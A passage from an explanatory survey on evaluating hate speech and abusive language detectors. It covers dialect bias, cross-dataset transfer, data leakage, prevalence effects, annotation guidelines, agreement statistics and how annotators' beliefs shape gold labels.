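Some remedies change the training instead, so the finished detector doesn't need information about who wrote a post. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the dialect of a post from the detector's internal representation, and the detector is trained to make that prediction harder. They report a substantial fall in false positives on African American English, with little effect on hate speech detection overall.

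Kim and colleagues measured the cost of a simpler remedy, adding dialect to the training data while keeping its total size the same. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Standard English in the training data | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Average gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
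| 99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |

In this case, overall accuracy went up after debiasing. But the harmful requests came from a benchmark of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the filter may have learned to tell the two sources apart. Its accuracy was close to 100 percent, which suggests that the test was easy. Posts near the boundary between rude and abusive would be much harder to classify, and debiasing is most likely to reduce accuracy there.

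Biased labels also distort measurements of how debiasing affects accuracy. In the example of the two detectors, replacing the one that copies the annotators with the one that is always right would lower measured accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, because 90 correct decisions out of 2,000 would count as errors. If measured accuracy falls after debiasing, a team should have annotators who know the dialect relabel the posts on which the old and new versions disagree before it concludes that the detector got worse.

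## Whether a detector works on other datasets, languages and periods

A platform that adopts a published detector will run it on posts that differ from the training data in topic, period and often language. Researchers usually estimate how well a detector will work on such posts with a cross-dataset test, training it on one dataset and scoring it on another. Scores nearly always fall, but the cause is harder to establish. The detector may have learned cues that only work on its own dataset, the two datasets may define abuse differently, or one may contain more abuse than the other.

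### Reading a cross-dataset grid

Researchers with several datasets usually train one detector on each and test every detector on all of them. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, did this with six datasets and fastText, a simple and fast text classifier, after reducing every dataset's labels to abusive or not abusive. Each row of their grid is a training set and each column a test set, so the diagonal holds the ordinary held-out scores. The figures are macro F1 in percent:

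| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

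The most common summary compares two cells in the same row:

absolute drop = score on the detector's own dataset − score on the other dataset

The detector trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets drops 19.3 points when it moves to the Kaggle data, which are Wikipedia comments. The one trained on Kumar's Facebook posts drops only 1.1 points, from 70.4 to 69.3, and so seems to transfer almost perfectly. But a detector trained on the Kaggle data scores 88.2 there. The Kaggle comments are easier to classify, and this hides how poorly the Kumar detector handles them. Comparing cells in the same column removes the difference in difficulty:

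transfer gap = score of a detector trained on the target dataset − score of the detector trained elsewhere

For the Kumar detector on the Kaggle data, the gap is 18.9 points.

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) reports all three scores needed to split a drop in this way. A Polish BERT model trained on general abuse from the website Wykop had an F1 of 0.875 on that kind of abuse, but only 0.568 on Facebook comments labelled for misogyny. When trained on the misogyny data instead, the same model scored 0.753 on those comments. So 0.122 of the 0.307 drop arises because the misogyny data are harder even for a detector trained on them, and the other 0.185 is the transfer gap. For a second model, HerBERT, the two parts were 0.070 and 0.253.

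These figures are rough because the misogyny test set has only 174 comments, which gives a margin of error of about seven points. All the comments come from discussions of one controversy about a celebrity. A detector trained on some of them could learn its vocabulary, which would raise the 0.753 and exaggerate the transfer gap.

### Ratios and averages

Other researchers report how much of the original score survives. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, define relative AUC for a detector trained on dataset D₁ and tested on D₂ as

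relative AUC = 100 × AUC(trained on D₁, tested on D₂) / AUC(trained on D₁, tested on D₁)

Their formula for out-of-domain AUC averages this ratio over K other datasets:

out-of-domain AUC = (1/K) × Σ relative AUC(D, Dₖ)

The values in their results tables, however, are averages of the AUCs themselves:

mean out-of-domain AUC = (1/K) × Σ AUC(trained on D, tested on Dₖ)

A detector's AUC on a new dataset and the ratio of that AUC to its original AUC can rank detectors in opposite orders, because the ratio favors weak detectors. A detector whose AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.58 keeps 97 percent of its score, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 keeps only 89 percent. Random scoring has an AUC of 0.5, so the first detector was barely better than chance to begin with. Subtracting 0.5 from every AUC before dividing gives 80 and 78 percent, which is fairer but still ranks the weaker detector first.

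This happened in Girón and colleagues' own experiments. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a checklist method, in which a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it dehumanises anyone. A small decision tree then learns from the labels how to combine the answers. These are some of the results for training on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, and testing on four others:

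| Detector | AUC on HateXplain | Mean out-of-domain AUC | Mean relative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, checklist | 0.710 | 0.731 | 103% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.926 | 0.832 | 90% |
| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.830 | 0.901 | 109% |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.924 | 0.658 | 71% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.149 | 0.288 | 194% |

With Llama, the checklist has the higher relative AUC, but the fine-tuned version did better on all four of the other datasets. With Mistral, the checklist did transfer better. DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, has by far the highest relative AUC but is the worst detector in the table. Its AUC of 0.149 on its own dataset means that it usually scored harmless posts above abusive ones, so something probably went wrong in training. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.851 on its own dataset and 0.712 on the others, for a relative AUC of about 84 percent.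 Relative AUC should therefore always be reported with the two scores used to calculate it.

### How far scores fall

Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed about a dozen cross-dataset studies and found that all types of model performed substantially worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Pre-BERT neural networks often lost around 30 points of F1. In a study of four datasets, BERT models lost 2 to 30 points of macro F1. Because the studies used different datasets, Yin and Zubiaga warn against ranking models by these figures. Detectors transferred better for broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" than for narrower kinds of hate speech.

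Detectors are often trained on many datasets at once to help them work on new ones. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combined English tweets from 13 datasets and removed near-duplicates, since several teams had searched for the same keywords. The best model averaged a macro F1 of 70.7 over twelve test sets when trained on all the data, compared with 61.0 when trained on the best single dataset. Much of the gain came from having about fifty times as many tweets, as the average was 64.0 with a mixed sample the size of the single dataset.

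The combined training data included tweets from every dataset in the average, so 70.7 doesn't show how the model would do on a new one. To test that, the researchers would have to leave one whole dataset out of training at a time. On tweets about prejudice against East Asians, a BERT model scored 19.8 when trained on a single dataset and 49.3 when trained on all of them. This is one of the most striking gains, but it isn't evidence of better detection, because 746 of the 767 test tweets counted as hateful and a program that flagged everything would also score 49.3.

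Ready-made detectors have the same problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, ran four of them on four benchmarks and report these F1 scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Detoxify | LFTW-RoBERTa | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBench | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| HateXplain | 63.5 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Davidson | 73.6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 71.8 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 55.5 |

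Detoxify was the weakest detector on three of the benchmarks and the strongest on the fourth, so a team that relied on one benchmark could easily choose the wrong detector. The score of 90.8 may not measure transfer. If Cardiff-RoBERTa is the model that Antypas and Camacho-Collados released from Cardiff University, its training data included Davidson's tweets.

Testing a detector across datasets can also reveal improvements that don't show up when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, fine-tuned recent models that convert text into lists of numbers capturing its meaning. The largest improvements over earlier methods were 1.10 points of macro F1 within a dataset and 20.35 points across datasets.

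### Drops that begin with an inflated score

Sometimes the score on the other dataset is realistic and the original one was too high. Wiegand and colleagues suspected this of the Waseem data, then the most widely used dataset for abusive language. Only 44 percent of its abusive tweets contained a word from their list of abusive words, so the abuse should have been difficult to detect. Scores were about 70 on Warner and Kumar, the two other datasets with much implicit abuse, but 80.5 on Waseem.

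The cause was how Waseem and Hovy had collected the tweets. Their search had turned up many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues then ran the detector on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70 percent of them, although at most 5 percent were abusive, so it must have flagged at least two-thirds of the harmless ones. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered macro F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Topic words probably affect the score more than this, since Wiegand and colleagues looked for them only among the 100 words most associated with abuse.

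Most of the abuse in the dataset also came from a few accounts. Two had written more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets, and one had written 99 percent of the racist ones. A detector could therefore score well by recognising how these users wrote. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated that a program that identified only two users and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless would have an F1 of 87 percent.

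Arango and colleagues also found that information about the test posts had reached the detector during training (data leakage) in two systems with published F1 scores of 93 and 94 percent. Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word representations from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had made three copies of each hateful tweet before splitting the data. If a random 15 percent of the copies go into the test set, a hateful test tweet has a 98 percent chance of having a copy in the training set (1 − 0.15²). A program that only memorised tweets would then score almost perfectly. Arango and colleagues illustrate the problem with a figure of 38 percent, but that is the share of all hateful tweets with copies in both the training and test sets, so it understates the leak.

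They corrected both systems and then made the tests progressively stricter:

| Test (macro F1, %) | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak removed | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Different dataset (SemEval 2019) | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The first two rows use three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the last two use only hateful or not, so the differences between the two pairs are approximate. Still, neither system did better on new authors from its own dataset than on a different dataset. Most of the apparent drop between datasets was therefore an error in the original scores. Splitting by author may make the test too hard, though, because the few remaining people who wrote hateful tweets may have written about different topics.

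To fix the dataset, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson data. F1 for the hateful class on SemEval rose from about 21 to 53 percent for one system and from 22 to 62 percent for the other. However, a system can raise its F1 just by flagging more tweets. Because 42 percent of the SemEval tweets are hateful, flagging every tweet would score 59 percent. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward extra flagging in this way, went from 54.2 to 53.4 for the first system and from 53.3 to 59.9 for the second, so only the second had become better at telling the two classes apart.

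### Prevalence mistaken for a failure to transfer

F1 depends on prevalence, as the comparison of benchmarks with ordinary posts showed, so it can change between datasets even if the detector's error rates don't. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, provide a case in which this affects the main conclusion. They wanted to know how much of a drop comes from changing the dataset and how much from changing the language. They trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, a collection of English tweets, and tested it on the English, French and Arabic parts of another dataset, MLMA. The drop in English measures the dataset effect, because the language stays the same. For the other two languages,

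language effect = drop in that language − drop in English

Ren and colleagues conclude that the dataset matters far more than the language. Macro F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on MLMA's English tweets, a dataset effect of 0.364. The language effect was 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic.

But about 30 percent of OLID's tweets are offensive, compared with 73 to 88 percent in the three parts of MLMA. On OLID, the detector caught 68 percent of offensive tweets, and its macro F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the others. Applying these two rates to MLMA shows what prevalence alone would do:

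| | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 88% | 80% | 73% |
| Macro F1 if the error rates had stayed the same | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Measured macro F1 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| Remaining shortfall | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 if everything were flagged | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Prevalence accounts for about half of the English drop. After correcting for it, the dataset effect is 0.18 and the language effect is 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic, so for Arabic the language matters more than the dataset. The calculation is rough, and each language's tweets come from a separate search, so topics change along with the language. In the last row, the detector did worse than a program that flagged everything, and its Arabic score is close to the 0.21 that a program would get by flagging nothing. It apparently missed most of the offensive Arabic tweets.

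Ren and colleagues also measured whether adapting the detector to new data made it worse on the original data. Training it further on 500 Arabic tweets raised its Arabic score to 0.684 but lowered its score on OLID from 0.795 to 0.655. After adaptation to MLMA's English tweets, the OLID score averaged 0.435 across three runs, which ranged from 0.248 to 0.686. Keeping OLID tweets in the training data limited the loss to about four points. A team that adapts a detector to a new setting should therefore test it again on the original data as well as on the new data.

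### New topics under the same labels

To isolate the effect of topics and wording, researchers have to keep the labelling rule fixed. Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*, came close with 28,000 tweets addressed to British members of parliament and professional footballers, both men and women. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The researchers trained models on two of the four groups and tested them on all four. These are the macro F1 scores:

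| Trained on tweets to | Tested on the same groups | Tested on the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.576 (MPs) |
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.560 (footballers) |
| Men | 0.718 | 0.724 (women) |
| Women | 0.722 | 0.690 (men) |

Models transferred much less well between sport and politics than between genders. On tweets to MPs, the model trained on tweets to footballers scored 0.106 below the one trained on tweets to MPs. In the other direction, the gap was 0.094. Between men and women, the gap was at most 0.028.

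Topic doesn't explain the whole gap in macro F1 between footballers and MPs. About 12 percent of the tweets to MPs were abusive, compared with 1 to 3 percent of those to footballers, and the share of critical tweets also differed greatly. Prevalence hardly varied between men and women. The team also changed its annotation procedure after the first batch because crowdworkers struggled with the task. Macro F1 averages over all four labels, so some of the gap may come from labels other than abuse.

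A model trained on 750 tweets to each of the four groups scored 0.701 overall, compared with 0.676 for a model trained on 3,000 tweets to male footballers, the best single group. When Williams and colleagues adapted a model to a new group, 125 tweets to that group usually produced a clear gain, and using more than 500 rarely added much.

### When the definition changes

Suppose a detector recognises offensive language perfectly, and a test set contains 100 offensive posts, 30 of which are hate speech. If only hate speech counts as a correct flag, the detector's precision is 30 percent and its F1 is 0.46, even though its ability to detect offensive language has generalised perfectly. A platform can conclude from such a drop that the detector doesn't match its policy, but not that the detector has trouble with unfamiliar posts.

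This may account for part of the Polish drop. Gajewska's label for neutral comments covers anything without prejudice or hostility based on gender, so an ordinary insult counts as neutral. A model trained to find all kinds of abuse would flag such an insult, and the flag would count as a mistake. Ren and colleagues' comparison has the opposite mismatch. They counted every MLMA tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so even a tweet labelled "fearful" counted as offensive.

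The checklist method can be used to estimate how much the rule matters. The language model gives the same ten answers about a post whatever the training dataset, and only the tree that combines them changes. For Mistral 24B, Girón and colleagues trained trees on three datasets and tested each on all three. A tree trained on the target dataset had an AUC only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than a tree trained on another one. For fine-tuned versions of the same model, the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.26. Differences in how the datasets weigh these ten features therefore seem to explain only a small part of the transfer gap. But ten yes-or-no answers can't capture every difference between definitions, so this probably underestimates how much the rule matters.

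### Countries and periods

A detector may handle a language well in one country and poorly in another, because people in each country attack different groups, use different slang and discuss different events. On HateDay's mostly English samples, Perspective's average precision was more than four times as high for India as for Kenya, though the difference in hate speech prevalence accounts for some of that gap.

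Evidence on whether detectors work across time periods is weaker. Antypas and Camacho-Collados cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues that found hate speech models brittle when tested on other periods. For a rougher test of their own, they had an expert label tweets from two awareness days in 2022, one for women's rights and one against homophobia and transphobia. The models trained on all the older datasets scored between 7 and 17 points lower on these tweets than on the datasets' own test sets.

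The fall can't be attributed to time alone, because the topics and the annotator were also new. The sample also has only 20 hateful tweets. One model scored 56.2 after training on 58,213 tweets and 78.3 after training on a balanced sample of 1,146, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how readily a model flags posts.

A better test would collect posts from one platform every month and have the same annotators label all of them by the same rule. The annotators would see the posts in shuffled order, so that any change in their labeling habits affects every month equally. Researchers could then train a detector on the first year and score it on held-out posts from that year and on each later month. Training a second detector on recent posts would show whether the newer months are harder to classify. If it also does badly on them, updating the training data won't help much.

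### What a grid can't show

The datasets in a grid are usually the ones that researchers could download. Most are in English and many come from Twitter, so a detector's average score across them is not an estimate of its performance in future settings. The Kaggle detector in the first grid averages 81.0 on Founta and Razavi, 62.2 on Warner, Waseem and Kumar, and 69.7 on all five. A team could correctly report any of these averages, so readers can judge a grid better if they see every cell. Labelling more posts in each dataset would not show which average a platform should expect. The platform would learn more by testing the detector on a few hundred of its own posts.

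Datasets used in cross-dataset tests may also overlap. Antypas and Camacho-Collados note that one of their sexism datasets includes relabelled tweets from Waseem and Hovy, and that another extends the same collection. Unless researchers remove the duplicates, a test across these datasets partly measures how well the detector has memorised its training data.

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which may include public test sets and their labels, a problem known as contamination. The datasets in Girón and colleagues' experiments had been public for years before some of the language models came out. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that does well on all of them has learned to recognise abuse in general or has seen the posts before.

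Giving a model the first half of a test post and asking it to complete the rest can expose contamination, because it is very unlikely to reproduce a long, unusual post word for word by chance. Failure to reproduce the post proves little, because a model can learn from a post without being able to repeat it verbatim. Unpublished data are less likely to be contaminated. Williams and colleagues kept their dataset private to protect the people in it, which also keeps its labels out of other companies' training data but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

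Posts written after the model's training ended are safer still, but a lower score on them could also be because language has changed or the new posts are harder. An older classifier with known training data can serve as a control. If its score falls by 4 points between the old and new posts and the language model's score falls by 11, contamination may explain the other 7 points.

### Taking a drop apart

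An evaluation can separate the causes by correcting one difference at a time. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.86 on its own dataset and 0.50 on posts from a new platform:

| Step | Original dataset | New platform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as first measured | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Drop original test posts that duplicate a training post or share an author with one | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
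| Relabel the new posts by the original rule | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Weight the new posts to match the original prevalence | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

In this example, the inflated original score accounts for 0.07 of the difference, the definition for 0.09 and prevalence for 0.13. The remaining 0.07 comes from topics, wording and anything else that makes the new posts harder for the original detector. To check whether the posts are harder in themselves or the detector transferred poorly, the team can train another detector on relabelled posts from the new platform. If it also scores about 0.72 there, the posts are harder and the original detector has transferred well. If it scores 0.79, the original detector could improve by learning from the new platform's posts.

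The size of each part depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because F1 doesn't change linearly with prevalence. Relabelling has to come before weighting, since a new rule changes how many posts count as abusive. Relabelling is also the most expensive step, but a random sample of a few hundred posts is enough to detect a large effect. When the language changes, the annotators must know both the new language and the original rule. A second test on professional translations of the original posts can show how much of the loss comes from the language itself.

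## Who decides what counts as abuse

Relabelling posts to match another dataset's rule works only if annotators can apply that rule consistently. Every measure so far compares a detector's output with a gold label, which depends on how researchers defined abuse, what they told the annotators, whom they hired and how they combined the answers. Each of these choices can change a detector's score even though the detector stays the same.

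### How a gold label is made

Röttger notes that researchers have no single definition of hate speech. Many use quasi-legal definitions, which take their list of protected groups from laws such as Britain's Equality Act 2010. Some of the cross-dataset tests showed that a detector built for one definition scores lower when the labels follow another.

Annotators use guidelines to apply the definition to particular posts. In pilot tests, Rahman and colleagues found that annotators were labelling many pornographic tweets as hateful, so the team changed its instructions. Under the earlier labels, a detector that correctly let those tweets through would have scored lower on recall. The team also split the judgement into smaller questions and had annotators justify their labels.

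The wording of the question also matters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in comments on German parties' TikTok accounts. When the researchers asked one broad question, agreement between annotators was only 0.175, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, though on different comments and with a slightly different statistic.

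Training and the number of annotators determine how many mistakes end up in the labels. Hakimi and colleagues tested eight recruits on 50 comments and kept six. Suppose that each annotator recognises 85 percent of abusive posts and wrongly marks 5 percent of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A detector that is right about every post would get these scores:

| Prevalence | Gold label | Measured precision | Measured recall | F1 |
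|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One annotator | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10% | Majority of three | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | One annotator | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.7% | Majority of three | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

When 0.7 percent of posts are abusive, more than half of the posts that most annotators label abusive are harmless, and a perfect detector appears to miss them. Samples of ordinary posts therefore need more careful labelling than benchmarks full of abuse. Adding annotators helps only if their mistakes are independent.

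The last step is to combine the annotators' answers. Suppose three annotators label 1,000 posts. All three call 40 posts abusive, two of the three call another 60 abusive, and only one calls another 100 abusive. A detector flags 36 of the first group, 42 of the second and 40 of the third, along with 32 of the 800 posts that no annotator called abusive.

| A post counts as abusive if | Abusive posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
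|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators say so | 40 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| At least two say so | 100 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| At least one says so | 200 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Every row uses the same detector and the same annotators' answers. If a paper reports an F1 of 0.67 without stating the rule for combining answers, readers can't compare that score with other scores.

### What agreement statistics measure

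The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts to which two annotators give the same label. When abuse is rare, this percentage is high even if the annotators pay no attention. Two annotators who each mark 1 percent of posts at random agree on 0.99² + 0.01² = 98 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

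Here the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction for chance to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also works when some labels are missing or when annotators use a rating scale.

Kappa has the opposite weakness. Agreement can be high and kappa low because one answer is much more common than the other, a paradox that *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits to Feinstein and Cicchetti. Suppose two annotators each recognise 90 percent of abusive posts and wrongly mark 2 percent of harmless ones, again independently:

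| | Half of posts abusive | 1% of posts abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which they agree | 89% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Chance that one marks a post the other has marked | 88% | 30% |

The annotators are equally careful in both samples, but the kappa of 0.27 in the second is a sign that many of its abusive labels are unreliable. The last row shows this more directly, and researchers could easily report it alongside kappa.

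The Davidson tweets show that annotators can have high overall agreement and still disagree about which tweets are hate speech. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the reported agreement was 92 percent, but a majority of annotators called only 5 percent of the tweets hate speech, and all of them did so for 1.3 percent. So only about a quarter of the tweets with the gold label "hate speech" had unanimous support.

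High agreement among annotators shows that their labels are repeatable, but the labels can still be wrong. Annotators may agree because they all misread a dialect, or because they saw only obvious cases. Low agreement can come from carelessness, unclear instructions or real differences of opinion. To tell which, a reader has to know whether the researchers wanted the annotators' opinions.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

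*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive labelling, in which they use their own judgement.

The researchers compared the two in an experiment with 200 of the Davidson tweets. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and everyone in a group labelled all the tweets:

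| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

These figures imply that the groups marked about 21, 17 and 20 percent of tweets as hateful, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the gap in kappa. The short definition made no difference. Annotators who received it disagreed about the same tweets as those who gave their personal opinion, which suggests that they were giving their opinions too.

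Platforms have good reason to prefer prescriptive labels. A platform promises to apply its policy to everyone, and a detector trained on a mixture of annotators' opinions can't do that. When annotators follow a written rule, their disagreements help with quality control, because they mean either that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for moderation.

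But someone still has to write the rule, and the people the abuse affects may have no say in it. Even guidelines as long as the 300 pages Facebook's moderators had in 2021 don't cover every post, so annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow these guidelines, but it would be just as high for bad guidelines that were equally clear.

Descriptive labels suit research on what people find hateful, because they show which posts divide people and along what lines. They can also show a platform how many of its users would object to a decision. But opinions have to be sampled, as in any survey. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and most datasets have only a few per post. It is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, because there is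 no correct answer to check against.

Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall between applying a single policy and recording the range of annotators' opinions. Dataset creators give annotators a brief definition, get back a mixture of opinions and treat the majority view as the truth. A detector can score high on such a dataset without following a policy or making decisions that most people would accept.

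### Who the annotators are

When annotators give their own judgement, their beliefs can matter a great deal. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. These are the correlations with their ratings, with a dash where the researchers found no clear association:

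| Annotator's beliefs | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means that these beliefs alone account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The annotators' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale, Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 and white participants 3.59. The two groups didn't differ clearly on the posts in African American English. Recruiting a racially mixed panel therefore doesn't guarantee a mixture of views.

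The researchers had chosen 15 clear examples, so the correlations may differ from those on typical posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swearing or slurs, with six ratings per post. Raters' racist beliefs were less strongly associated with their ratings of the anti-Black posts than in the first study. For posts in African American English, conservative politics was more strongly associated with ratings of racism than in the first study.

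*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which used posts about American elections, reports that conservatives applied the label "hate speech" more often than other annotators, so conservative annotators aren't always more lenient. The effect of politics therefore seems to depend on who is attacking whom. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that experience of harassment was also among the factors that influenced what people considered toxic, and that 85 percent of comments drew some disagreement.

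A majority vote can exaggerate these differences. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would call a certain post abusive. A panel of three from the first group would label it abusive 78 percent of the time, and a panel of three from the second group 35 percent of the time. The vote widens the gap from 30 percentage points between individual judgments to 43 between gold labels.

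How well a detector appears to perform can depend on who labels the posts. On the anti-Black posts in the second study, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so it is only weak evidence that Perspective's scores were closer to the first group's ratings.

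### Scoring against individuals

Gordon and colleagues asked how well detectors perform when every annotator's opinion counts, including those that a majority vote discards. They used 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had collected, each labeled by at least four people, and some by ten or more.

Some disagreement is only noise, because people sometimes give a different answer when they see the same comment again. The researchers wanted to keep each person's usual answer and remove the slips. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p, two answers to the same comment differ with probability

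r = 2p(1 − p)

which gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The Jigsaw data contain about 100,000 repeated labels. For comments that 55 to 60 percent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so p is 0.176. The share of people whose usual answer is "toxic" is then

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For an observed share of 60 percent, the corrected share is 65 percent. The correction moves each comment closer to consensus without removing the real disagreement. The researchers then scored two systems against the corrected opinions. One was an imaginary detector that always gives the majority's answer, and the other was a neural network built for a public competition on the same data:

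| | Scored against majority labels | Scored against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Majority predictor: AUC | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Majority predictor: precision | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| Majority predictor: recall | 1.000 | 0.494 |
| Neural network: AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Neural network: precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Neural network: recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

The recall of 0.494 means that when someone considers a comment toxic, the majority agrees only about half the time. By the same method, a majority predictor for recognising objects in photographs was still 91 percent accurate, so the drop is much larger for toxicity than for a task with clearer answers.

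The correction for noise is imperfect. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times. It closed only 27 percent of the gap between accuracy measured with single answers and accuracy measured with people's usual answers. Estimating p another way gave the majority predictor an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734.

Gordon and colleagues also describe the majority predictor's scores as the best that any classifier could achieve. This holds for accuracy but not for AUC, because the predictor outputs only yes or no and can't rank comments within each class. Suppose ten people rate three comments, and eight, four and none of them call the comments toxic. Predicting the majority label gives an AUC of 0.78, while ranking the comments by the share of raters who call them toxic gives 0.87. Disagreement therefore limits automatic removal more than it limits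 a review queue, which can use the ranking.

These lower scores measure how many people would agree with a detector's decisions. If a platform has a written policy, a detector can apply it correctly and still make decisions that half the annotators disagree with. A low score may therefore be a reason to reconsider the policy rather than the detector.

### Alternatives to one majority label

#### Predicting each annotator

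A model can learn to predict how each annotator would label a post. Researchers can then score its predictions separately for each annotator, so a minority's views still count. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that language models could predict these labels well when the prompt included examples of labelled text.

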